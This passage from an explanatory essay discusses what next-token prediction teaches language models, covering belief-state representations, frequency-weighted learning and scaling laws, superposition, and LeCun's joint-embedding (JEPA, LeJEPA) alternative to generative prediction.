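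The advantage is at most √(k · d/2), where d is the average KL divergence per token. With d = 0.001 nats and k = 10, the bound is about 0.07. But calculating d from the loss requires knowing the entropy of the text.

Their main theorem avoids this by comparing the losses of two models. Suppose a test detects the model's text with advantage α. Reducing the probability of each continuation that the test flags by a factor of e^(−α), and rescaling, gives a model whose average log loss is lower by at least α²/4k nats per token. If the test is a small RNN, a somewhat larger RNN can compute the new probabilities. So if moving to a slightly larger network lowers the minimum loss by less than ε²/4k, no test of the given size has an advantage above ε. For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. A developer can look for a network size that meets this condition without knowing any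 of the tests. Cao and Vempala prove that, if the first network size is drawn at random from a large enough range, trying two sizes is enough with probability at least 0.9.

This gives a precise sense in which predicting one token at a time teaches long-range structure. However, the theorem is about RNNs, and it assumes that training finds the lowest-loss network of each size, which gradient descent may not do. The guarantee covers only tests that look at k tokens and are no larger than a chosen size. It is also an average over the corpus, so mistakes that occur only after one in 10,000 openings can add at most 0.0001 to any test's advantage.

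The guarantee also depends on computing time. The size of the network grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the test, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k because the proof's construction sums over every possible continuation of k tokens. This lets the theorem hold alongside Yudkowsky's factoring example. A small test can check the factors by multiplying them, and a network with exponential time could find them by trying all possibilities. Cao and Vempala prove that, with realistic computing time, a language model must fail on large enough numbers if factoring is as hard as it seems.

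### Belief states inside trained networks

Neither the chain rule nor Cao and Vempala's theorem describes what happens inside a transformer. Shai and colleagues investigated this by training small transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Here the belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After each token, an ideal observer multiplies the list by a table of the probabilities of emitting that token while moving from one state to another, then rescales it to add up to one. The list also gives the probability of any future string, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows, so similar lists give similar probabilities for future strings.

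With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one such machine, Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3's output, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the ideal observer's beliefs. The map's outputs formed the same fractal, even on data held out from the fitting, but not when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. The match improved as the loss fell, though *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) notes that it was weaker at some points midway through training.

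Mess3 cannot show that a network keeps more than it needs for the next token, because its belief states can be computed from the next-token probabilities. A second machine, which emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, is a better test. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues could recover the beliefs from all the layers together but not from any single layer. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

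A transformer can reach the optimum without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one, built by hand, that does this on the same task. Their own result is therefore evidence about what gradient descent tends to find, and it covers only machines with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect a full belief state to need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress it. They leave open what the compression would keep.

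In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters, rather than toy networks. They gave each language model 20,000-letter prompts, one from each of 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training. Three of the four families of hidden Markov model were designed for the study, so they were probably not in the pretraining data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, a linear map from the best layer's activations recovered the ideal beliefs about the hidden state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two families, the activations contained information about these beliefs that could not be derived from next-token probabilities.

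Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief encoded in the activations with a different one. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the models use the representation. But some of the effect could come from the next-token probabilities that any belief contains, and the researchers did not establish whether the rest of the belief influences predictions further ahead. The models were also not always close to ideal predictors. The largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks at only the last three to five letters, even though the researchers had chosen machines that the models could predict well.

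### How far each guarantee reaches

A model at the exact optimum of the log loss gives correct probabilities in common and rare contexts alike. Any ranking of facts by importance can therefore affect only the errors that remain when training stops short of the optimum. The guarantees that still hold in that case mostly apply to averages.

| Guarantee | When it holds | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
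| Probabilities that suffice for any decision about the text | Only at the exact optimum | Predictions |
| The correct distribution of the whole future | Only at the exact optimum, in every context | Predictions |
| A loss of at most √(2 · KL) on decisions | For any model, but empty for rare kinds of context when only the corpus average is known | Predictions |
| Near-best results for a whole class of losses | On average, relative to a comparison class, if the forecaster is also multicalibrated or meets a similar condition | Predictions |
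| Text that bounded tests cannot tell from the corpus | On average over openings, for the lowest-loss RNN once slightly larger ones barely improve | Predictions |
| A belief state in the network's memory | For an RNN at the exact optimum | Internal representation |
| A belief state in a transformer's final layer | Not guaranteed even at the exact optimum; experiments on small machines find it in some cases | Internal representation |

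## The view that corpus frequencies and the loss act as an implicit goal

A real network does not reach the minimum log loss, so it leaves some things out. Some researchers argue that the corpus and the loss determine what it leaves out, and that this amounts to a goal, in the sense of a ranking of what is worth representing, even though nobody chose it.

### Whether an abstraction needs a goal

The argument also applies beyond language models. The LessWrong post *No Abstraction Without a Goal* argues that a summary can keep the useful information and drop the rest only if the information is useful for some purpose. For example, a scout who returns from enemy territory tells his general how many bombers are in the hangar and leaves out the bluejays. Anyone who read enough of his reports could guess the general's goal.

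Commenters objected that abstractions have goals by definition. If the scout had come back with a list of birds and ants, one could always invent a goal for that abstraction too, such as cataloguing wildlife. *No Abstraction Without a Goal* replies that a summary is still evidence about goals because it makes some of them more likely than others.

Another commenter argued that the number of bombers matters for reasons that have little to do with the general. On this view, bombers affect who will control the land and what will be left standing on it, which in turn affects many other things, whereas bluejays affect very little. So nearly anyone trying to predict the region's future would want the bomber count. This is close to Wentworth's idea that natural abstractions carry the information that matters far away. But bluejays also affect many things, including the position of every seed they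 move, so the argument requires someone to decide that a million seeds count for less than one change of government.

Alfred Harwood gives a more concrete argument in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He thinks that minds will converge as Wentworth predicts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computation. To isolate the effect of goals, he imagines a six-by-six board of black or white pixels and two players who can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the middle. Both see the same board and must use short programs, so neither can store a separate rule for every pixel. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle". He did not train any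 players, but the prediction is hard to doubt.

Wentworth answered in the comments that systems do not need similar goals to converge, and that a failure to converge under different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify his hypothesis. His condition is that the goals and environment must require fairly general abilities and the system must acquire them. He thinks every environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, that weaker or narrower systems use only part of the set, and that reasoning must use these abstractions to be both efficient and correct. The pixel game requires no general ability. Its pixels also don't affect one another, so nothing about the board itself makes one grouping better than another for prediction.

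A different commenter put both players on the same board, so that player A also needs B's concepts to predict which pixels B will flip. A language model is in a similar position, because its corpus records many people with different aims. This seems to favour neutrality, since predicting everybody's text requires everybody's concepts. But if the record contains 999 games by A for every game by B, and the predictor has room for only one pair of concepts, it will get the lowest loss with A's pair, "top half" and "bottom half".

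The pressure, temperature and volume of a gas say a lot about its later behaviour, and physicists treat them as its natural summary. Wentworth argues that they are the best summary even for someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be much later. The molecules move chaotically, like the bouncing balls in his example, so nobody who measures with ordinary precision could predict that molecule's position better than these three quantities allow.

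On this reply, pressure doesn't depend on what an observer cares about, but it still depends on what the observer can detect, and Wentworth accepts that. He expects capable agents to close much of the gap with instruments, as people did when they learned to use infrared and radio. Observers still have to choose how much of what they detect to throw away. The corpus determines what a language model can detect, the model's capacity limits how much it can keep, and the loss determines which part is worth keeping.

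### Frequency times bits saved

Suppose some piece of knowledge helps to predict a fraction f of the tokens in a corpus and lowers the log loss on those tokens by an average of b bits. Because the total loss is an unweighted sum over tokens, the average loss per token falls by f × b, regardless of any other property of the knowledge.

| | A common pattern of wording | A rare fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
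| How often it helps | Once in 1,000 tokens | Once in 10 million tokens |
| Bits saved each time | 2 | 10 |
| Average saving per token | 0.002 bits | 0.000001 bits |

Suppose learning a pattern, such as where writers tend to put a comma, reduces the total training loss 2,000 times as much as learning a fact, such as that two common medicines are deadly together. If the fact saves 10 bits each time it comes up, it already raises the probability of the correct word from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. To reduce the loss as much as the pattern does, it would have to save 20,000 bits each time.

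The logarithm gives rare facts slightly more weight, since a network loses more bits on words to which it gave lower probability. But bits vary over a much narrower range than frequencies do. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 100,278 tokens in OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary would lose 16.6 bits per token, so knowledge rarely saves much more than that on a single token, while some patterns are billions of times more common than some facts. Frequency therefore determines most of the ranking.

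If some pieces of knowledge take up more parameters than others, a network with limited capacity does best by learning them roughly in order of f × b per parameter. A fact that took 1/2,000 as many parameters as the pattern would be an equally good use of that capacity.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, prove an exact version of this view for a simple linear network that learns a mixture of tasks under squared error. Each task has several features, which account for different amounts of its loss. A network with room for N features minimizes its loss by keeping the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the loss the feature removes on that task.

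In an invented example, one task has a frequency of 95% and another 5%, and the features of each remove 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25 of a unit of loss. Multiplying by frequency gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses all of them on the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. With room for a fifth, it learns the rare task's first feature before the common task's fifth, whereas ranking by frequency alone would reverse that order.

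The smaller network could have represented the rare task, since even a network with room for one feature would have learned the main part of it if trained on that task alone. Huang and colleagues also show that if a network below the critical size does learn the rare feature, later training on the common task erases it. They trained networks of various widths on a mixture of 32 tasks, and the results matched the predicted order.

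### The quantization model

If networks learn things in order of usefulness, the frequencies in the corpus should predict how the loss falls as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked this out. They assume that the knowledge needed for prediction comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not learned. A quantum could be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. They also assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies of use follow a power law. The k-th most used quantum has frequency

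p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to one.

Suppose that each token depends on at most one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the average loss on its tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens they cover and b on the rest, so

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

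The sum in brackets is close to the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, divided by ζ(α+1). The integral is n^−α / α, which gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The reducible loss, the part above a, therefore falls as n^(−α). With α = 0.1, halving it requires n to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, it also requires 1,024 times as many parameters.

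The amount of data also limits learning. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the reducible loss falls with corpus size D as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2,048 times as much text.

The formula also shows how far down the ranking a network would get with α = 0.1:

| Quanta learned | How often text uses the last one learned | Share of tokens that depend on a quantum not yet learned |
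| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Once in 21,000 tokens | 47% |
| 1 million | Once in 42 million tokens | 24% |
| 1 billion | Once in 84 billion tokens | 12% |

In this version, every quantum saves the same number of bits, so the learning order depends only on frequency. Michaud and colleagues repeated the derivation with other assumptions about the savings and still got exact or approximate power laws.

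Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a single subtask usually dropped suddenly, but the average over all of them fell smoothly, as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can produce a smooth curve when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built into this dataset.

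Natural language is a harder test of the quantization model. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measures the loss of the Pythia models, open language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding layers. The paper leaves out the largest of the seven models because it did not fit the curve, and the loss of the other six fell with size at an exponent of 0.083. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. If the quantization model is right, the frequencies of the quanta should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08.

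To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together those that would have pushed its parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider this compatible with −1.08.

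The agreement is weak evidence. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44. To halve its reducible loss, a network needs about five times as many quanta at the upper end and more than 30 million times as many at the lower end. The sample also contained only tokens the small model already predicted well, so it left out the skills the model lacked. Michaud and colleagues consider separate quanta their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of just one, which could mean that many quanta contribute to each prediction or that there are no discrete quanta at all.

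### Other accounts of what networks learn first

Michaud and colleagues also suggested that quanta might depend on one another, so that a network cannot learn some until it has learned others. Later work has studied these dependencies and the effect of the training algorithm.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long, as it would have if learning speed were proportional to frequency. The network started to make rapid progress on the rarer task just after finishing the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

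Their explanation concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the combined error signal, and in their simplified model the time to learn a rare skill is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. SignGD uses only the direction of the signal and moves every parameter by the same amount. The common skill determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it, and then the rare skill does, so the delay is about the same however rare the skill is. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between the two. In these simulations the model had room for both skills, so frequency determined which skill it learned first, and the optimizer determined how long the rare skill was delayed.

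Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, replace frequency with the ratio of how often the data require a computation to how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. They also account for prerequisites. A network that needs the eighth power of a number on every example may still learn to square numbers first, because squaring three times gives the eighth power. With 64 equally difficult tasks, the network tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning).

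Minniti and colleagues then gave networks tasks in which a "child" task built on a "parent" task. When the child was only slightly more frequent than its parent, the networks learned the parent first. When it was five times as frequent, they learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent. The functions to be learned were the same in both cases, so frequencies can change how a network represents something as well as whether it does. The researchers have not tested their account on natural language or large models.

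*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that pretraining follows a similar implicit curriculum, in which simple skills come before the skills that combine them, and that different language models share this order. If they do, part of the ranking would come from the structure of the skills, which would support Wentworth's hypothesis. But models could also share an order because many of them learn from largely the same web pages.

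In the accounts of Liu, Minniti and their colleagues, frequency is one factor among others, and neither account includes a term for how much a skill matters to anyone.

### Importance, sparsity and superposition

The networks in Huang and colleagues' proof are linear, so they can keep only as many features as they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person, that the network stores as a direction in its activations. Real networks are nonlinear and can store more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap. This is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

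Each input in their experiments was a list of feature values. Each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer numbers and then tried to recover it, setting any negative output to zero. The loss was

Σ I_i (x_i − x_i′)²

where x_i is the true value of feature i, x_i′ is the recovered value, and I_i is the feature's importance. The researchers set the importances by hand. In pretraining nobody does this, and the corresponding weight is the amount by which knowing the feature lowers the log loss when it is present.

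The simplest case has two features and a single dimension. Let each feature be present with probability p = 1 − S, and let the importances be 1 and I, with I below 1. The network can store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second. Its expected loss is then

I (p/3 − p²/4)

It can also store both, using positive numbers for the first and negative numbers for the second. If only one is present, the network recovers it perfectly. If both are present, they partly cancel, and each comes out too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is

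(1 + I) p² / 6

Storing both is better when p is less than 4I / (2 + 5I). A second feature with a tenth of the first's importance is worth storing if each feature is present in fewer than 16% of inputs. At a hundredth of the importance, the limit is about 2%. Making both features rarer reduces the benefit of storing the second in proportion to p, but reduces the harm from overlap in proportion to p², so a network can usefully store more features when all of them are rare.

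Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped only the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The change between arrangements was usually abrupt. Whether a feature got its own dimension, shared one, or went unlearned depended on its importance and how often it was present.

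This weakens the ranking without abolishing it. The opposite-pair arrangement at most doubles the number of features that a network can store without interference when one feature is present at a time. Beyond that, one feature partly activates others, and the network has to filter out the errors. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a similar model that gives all features equal importance but each its own firing probability. Depending on the data and the width of the network, the solution with the lowest loss can still leave some features with little or no representation. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks, and both models reconstruct their input instead of predicting the next token.

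### Replies to the argument

One reply, which seems right, is that a ranking is not a goal unless something pursues it. In the discussion under *No Abstraction Without a Goal*, the post's writer similarly conceded that "goal" is not the best word for what selection processes move towards. The argument from frequency therefore does not count against the claim that a pretrained model lacks preferences. It still bears on the claim that the model's representation serves every purpose equally well, because a pharmacist using a model that lacks the fact about the two medicines is worse off than a copy editor using the same model, whether or not anything pursued that result.

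A second reply is that frequency reflects the world, so a learner that gives more weight to common things is just being accurate. This is partly true, and it answers the charge that somebody has biased the training, but the training still favours common things over rare ones. The frequencies in a corpus also depend on which subjects people choose to write about. Even a perfect record of events would contain few deadly combinations of medicines, because they rarely happen. Weighting by frequency is best for someone whose later needs come up in the same proportions as in the corpus, which describes the average of a great many users fairly well but a specialist badly.

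The strongest reply is that the ranking matters only while a network lacks the capacity to keep everything. This holds in each of the models above. In Huang and colleagues' proof, a wider network keeps every feature that a narrower one keeps and adds less useful ones. In their experiments with language models of up to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned rare tasks. Wentworth answers Harwood in the same way, as he expects differences in goals to matter less as systems become more capable.

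The strength of this reply depends on how quickly the ranking stops mattering as models grow. Under the quantization model with α = 0.1, each thousandfold increase in the number of quanta learned halves the share of tokens that depend on something the network hasn't learned. The unlearned quanta are also the rarest, so scaling doesn't help with a purpose that depends on them until the network learns them, and more parameters don't help with a fact that appears too few times in the corpus to be learned. If α is closer to 0.4, as the measurement on Pythia also allows, the same increase would cut the share by a factor of about 16, and the ranking would matter much less for large models.

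## The view that models should predict representations instead of raw data

A network that can't learn everything might learn more of what matters if it had less to predict. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for a version of this idea since 2022. He objects to generative prediction, in which a model learns to predict the raw data, such as the pixels of a video. He prefers joint-embedding prediction, in which a model learns to predict a learned summary of the missing data. LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to co-found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

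### Details that cost more than they are worth

LeCun (2022) set out the argument in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A generative video model has to predict every pixel of every future frame, including the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond. No model can predict these details accurately for long without enormous resources, and someone planning a route across the room doesn't need them.

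The frequency argument also applies to pixels. A 224-by-224 frame has 50,176 of them. If the loss weights them equally, a ball that covers 100 pixels gets 0.2% of the weight, and the carpet may get most of the rest.

A second difficulty is that several futures may be possible. Suppose a car approaches a fork and is equally likely to go left or right. If training uses squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible frames, which shows a faint car on each branch. A language model avoids this because it assigns a probability to every token, so it can put half on "left" and half on "right". Nobody can list a probability for every possible frame, since the number of possible colour frames of this size has more than 362,000 digits.

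LeCun has not softened his position. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of an April lecture, he writes that generative prediction "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences" but does not work for images, video or sensor data. At a summit in July, he said that video generators invent plausible details, which hides the problem (*LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal, 2026). In his September keynote to a computer vision conference, he gave the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room (*Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, Leiphone, 2026). The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information.

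The camera example does not by itself count against generative prediction. The next sentence of a letter also depends on things that aren't in the letter, and the log loss handles this by rewarding accurate probabilities. Pure noise takes little capacity to model, because the best prediction is the same probability distribution every time. Details that a model can partly predict take more capacity. Each pixel of a carpet helps predict its neighbours, so a generative model can lower its loss a great deal by learning the weave. *VJEPA* (2026), a probabilistic variant of LeCun's proposal, objects that generative models must model "nuisance variability" that is irrelevant to later tasks. Unlike *VJEPA*, LeCun's April slides advise researchers to abandon probabilistic models altogether.

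### How joint-embedding prediction works

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input. LeCun calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The image version in *Self Supervised Learning From Images With a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) works roughly as follows:

1. A program picks one block of a picture as the context and several other blocks as targets.
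2. A network called the context encoder turns the context block into an embedding, s_x.
3. A second network, the target encoder, computes an embedding s_y for each target block.
4. A third network, the predictor, receives s_x and the position of a target block, and outputs a guess at s_y.
5. The loss is the distance between the guess and the actual s_y, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

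No step compares pixels. If the target encoder gives the same embedding to two pictures that differ only in the carpet, the predictor doesn't have to predict the carpet. For the car at the fork, the embeddings might contain the car's position, direction and speed, but not the trees beside the road. The drawback is that the model can't draw the missing part.

The embedding still has to show which way the car went. LeCun handles this by giving the predictor an extra input z, a latent variable, which holds what the context can't reveal. The loss is then

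D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D is the distance, and the system uses whichever value of z makes it smallest. Here z could be 0 for left and 1 for right. Its size matters, because if z could hold as many numbers as s_y, the predictor could ignore the context and copy the answer from z.

LeCun also wants to stack these models. A driver can predict the car's exact path over the next few seconds, but over the next hour can predict only roughly when it will arrive. A lower level would keep detail and predict a short way ahead, while a higher level would drop detail and predict further. The higher level is an abstraction in the sense used earlier, and the details it drops are those that can't be predicted over the longer time.

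### Collapse

Nothing in the five steps requires the embeddings to contain any information. If both encoders output the same list of numbers for every picture, the predictor can learn that list and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the embeddings vary in only a few directions, leaving the other dimensions unused. Ordinary next-token prediction can't collapse like this because the corpus fixes the target, so the network can't change it to make prediction easier.

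Contrastive methods pull together the embeddings of related inputs, such as two parts of one picture, and prevent collapse by pushing apart the embeddings of unrelated ones. LeCun objects that the number of unrelated examples needed may grow exponentially with the size of the embedding.

Distillation methods make the target encoder a slow-moving average of the context encoder and use the prediction error to adjust only the context encoder and the predictor. The constant solution still has zero loss, but training usually doesn't reach it. The 2023 image model used this approach. Mo and Tong reported that the moving average did not entirely prevent collapse, and their variant, C-JEPA, adds terms from another method, VICReg.

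VICReg belongs to a family of methods that maximise the information in the embeddings. It adds two penalties to the prediction error, both computed over a batch of inputs. One applies if any component of the embedding varies too little across the batch, and the other applies if two components are correlated. The first penalises a constant embedding, and the second penalises an embedding that repeats one number many times.

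Embeddings can pass even these tests and still all lie on two crossed lines. This happens if the second component always equals the first or its negative, with equal probability. Both components vary enough, and their correlation is zero. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses an X-shaped distribution of this kind to argue for a stricter test.

### How preventing collapse decides what to keep

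The need to retain information pushes an encoder to keep everything, while the prediction error pushes it to drop whatever it can't predict, so what it keeps depends on the balance between the two. LeCun (2022) acknowledges that the designs of the encoders and predictor implicitly determine what the model leaves out.

As a simplified case, let the two inputs be an earlier and a later frame of the same video, and suppose VICReg holds each component of the embedding at a variance of 1. If a component stores a feature whose correlation between the two frames is ρ, its prediction error is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). The error depends only on ρ, so features are ranked by correlation regardless of their original size. But for a model that predicts pixels under squared error, knowing the feature reduces the error by the feature's variance times ρ².

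With invented numbers:

| Feature | Variance in pixels | Correlation between frames | Reduction in squared pixel error | Error in the embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of the scene | 100 | 0.9 | 81 | 0.2 |
| Position of a ball | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Channel logo in the corner | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Lean of a pedestrian about to cross | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.6 |

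If each model can keep only one feature, the pixel model keeps the brightness and the joint-embedding model keeps the logo. If each can keep two, the joint-embedding model adds the ball, as LeCun would hope. Neither model is trained to prioritize the pedestrian, whose movement matters most to a driver. Joint-embedding training favors stable features instead of large ones.

Squared error partly explains which features the pixel model favors. If the features are independent and normally distributed, a generative model that trains on the log loss and also learns the size of its own errors saves −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits on each feature. It saves 4.5 bits on the logo, 2.8 on the ball, 1.2 on the brightness and 0.03 on the pedestrian. This ranks the features in the same order as the embedding does, so in this case both objectives favor carrying forward the same facts. They differ on the carpet, because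 a generative model must also learn how the pixels within a frame depend on one another.

Designers also influence what the encoder learns by choosing how the two inputs differ. If a program randomly tints each copy of a picture, colour in one copy no longer predicts colour in the other, so the encoder learns to drop it, which would be bad for identifying flowers. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction*, proved for simplified models that neither joint embedding nor reconstruction reaches the best possible result, even with unlimited data, unless such alterations match the irrelevant features to some minimum degree. Joint embedding requires a weaker match, so it is preferable when the irrelevant features are large, but the designer must still know which features are irrelevant.

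In his 2025 lecture slides, LeCun calls for a universal model that finds dependencies "in a task-independent way". But in his 2022 paper he suggests adding outputs trained to predict variables the designers know to be relevant. Choosing those variables would give the model a stated goal, which could keep the pedestrian in its representation.

### LeJEPA and neutrality between unknown tasks

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, argues that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian when their future uses are unknown. This distribution is a bell curve with the same spread in every direction and no correlation between directions.

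In the first part of the derivation, someone freezes the encoder and fits a linear rule that predicts a new quantity from the embeddings, using a limited number of noisy examples. The total uncertainty in the fitted rule is proportional to the sum of 1/v over all directions, where v is the spread (variance) of the embeddings in each direction. If the total spread is fixed, this sum is smallest when the spread is equal in all directions. With two directions and a total of 2, an even split gives 1/1 + 1/1 = 2, while a split of 1.8 and 0.2 gives about 5.6, so the fitted rule is 2.8 times as uncertain.

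People often add a penalty on large coefficients, which shrinks the fitted effect in each direction to v/(v + c) of its true size, where c is the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.2, the even embedding recovers 83% of the effect in both directions. The uneven one recovers 90% in the first and 50% in the second. So the uneven embedding is better for a task that depends only on the first direction, and the even one is better if the task could depend on either. Balestriero and LeCun describe their aim as minimizing worst-case risk.

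Embeddings can be spread equally in every direction without following a bell curve. The reason to prefer a bell curve comes from methods that predict a new case by averaging nearby examples. If the examples are denser on one side of the new case, the average is biased towards that side, and this error grows with how steeply the density of the embeddings changes. Under some smoothness assumptions, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this error among distributions with the same total spread.

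To enforce the shape, LeJEPA projects each batch of embeddings onto many random directions, about 1,000 by default, and penalises any projection that departs from a standard bell curve. Matching the bell curve in every direction would guarantee the right distribution overall. On the two crossed lines, a projection at 45 degrees puts half the points exactly at zero, which the test detects. The whole loss is

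(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × departure from the Gaussian

with λ = 0.05 as the recommended setting. It needs no moving average and no predictor to avoid collapse. A large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, with only a linear classifier trained on top.

The log loss weights each purpose by how often text in the corpus serves it. LeJEPA is meant to treat all purposes equally, including rare ones, by giving each direction of the embedding the same spread. This could in principle preserve information needed for rare purposes that the log loss would give little weight.

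But the proof covers only how embeddings arrange the information they contain. In the linear part of the proof, Balestriero and LeCun compare two embeddings that capture the same features and differ only in how far they stretch each one. The proof doesn't show which features an embedding should capture. The prediction error and the choice of inputs determine that, so an evenly spread embedding could still contain the logo and omit the pedestrian.

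The Gaussian target is also open to dispute. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, including LeCun and Balestriero, point out that it favours dense embeddings, in which most numbers are nonzero for every input. They propose a different target for sparse embeddings, in which many numbers are zero. The best target therefore depends on what counts as a good embedding, even when the later tasks are unspecified.

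### The case for keeping next-token prediction

Much of LeCun's argument doesn't apply to text, because the writer has already done the encoder's job of leaving out detail. Someone who writes "the car turned left" omits the trees and the pavement, and uses a few tokens to state what a video would show in millions of pixels. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* itself describes generative prediction as "astonishingly successful" for language. But the compression in text reflects the writers' purposes, since they decided what to leave out.

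The same point weakens LeCun's comparison of data. His April slides estimate that a child's optic nerves carry 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in four years, more than the text used to train a large language model, which is about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. But if most visual detail is worth dropping, as he argues, the two totals aren't directly comparable, because a byte of text probably contains much more of what a good encoder would keep than a byte of visual data does.

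Text has some unpredictable detail, such as whether a writer chooses "film" or "movie". A joint-embedding model could treat these words alike, whereas a language model has to learn who tends to use which. But there is no established way to do this for language. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) takes the lack of JEPA-style language models as evidence that such objectives are hard to design. The approach is further along in models that combine text and images. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1.6 billion parameters performed comparably to established vision-language models on four question-answering datasets.

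Next-token prediction also handles several kinds of prediction without a separate predictor for each. Zhu notes that the same objective can teach a model to predict an action from a situation, an outcome from an action, or the action that led from one situation to another, depending on which part of the record comes next.

LeCun's claim that generative prediction doesn't work is more contentious for video. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT agrees that the physical world differs from language because its data are continuous, but MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* presents generative video models as a promising start for robotics. Zhu treats predicting observations and predicting embeddings as two legitimate designs that capture different knowledge.

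Another advantage of the log loss is that it needs no safeguard against collapse. A model that ignored the context could do no better than output the overall token frequencies, which would give it a high loss. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose an anti-collapse penalty, a choice that could introduce their own preferences.

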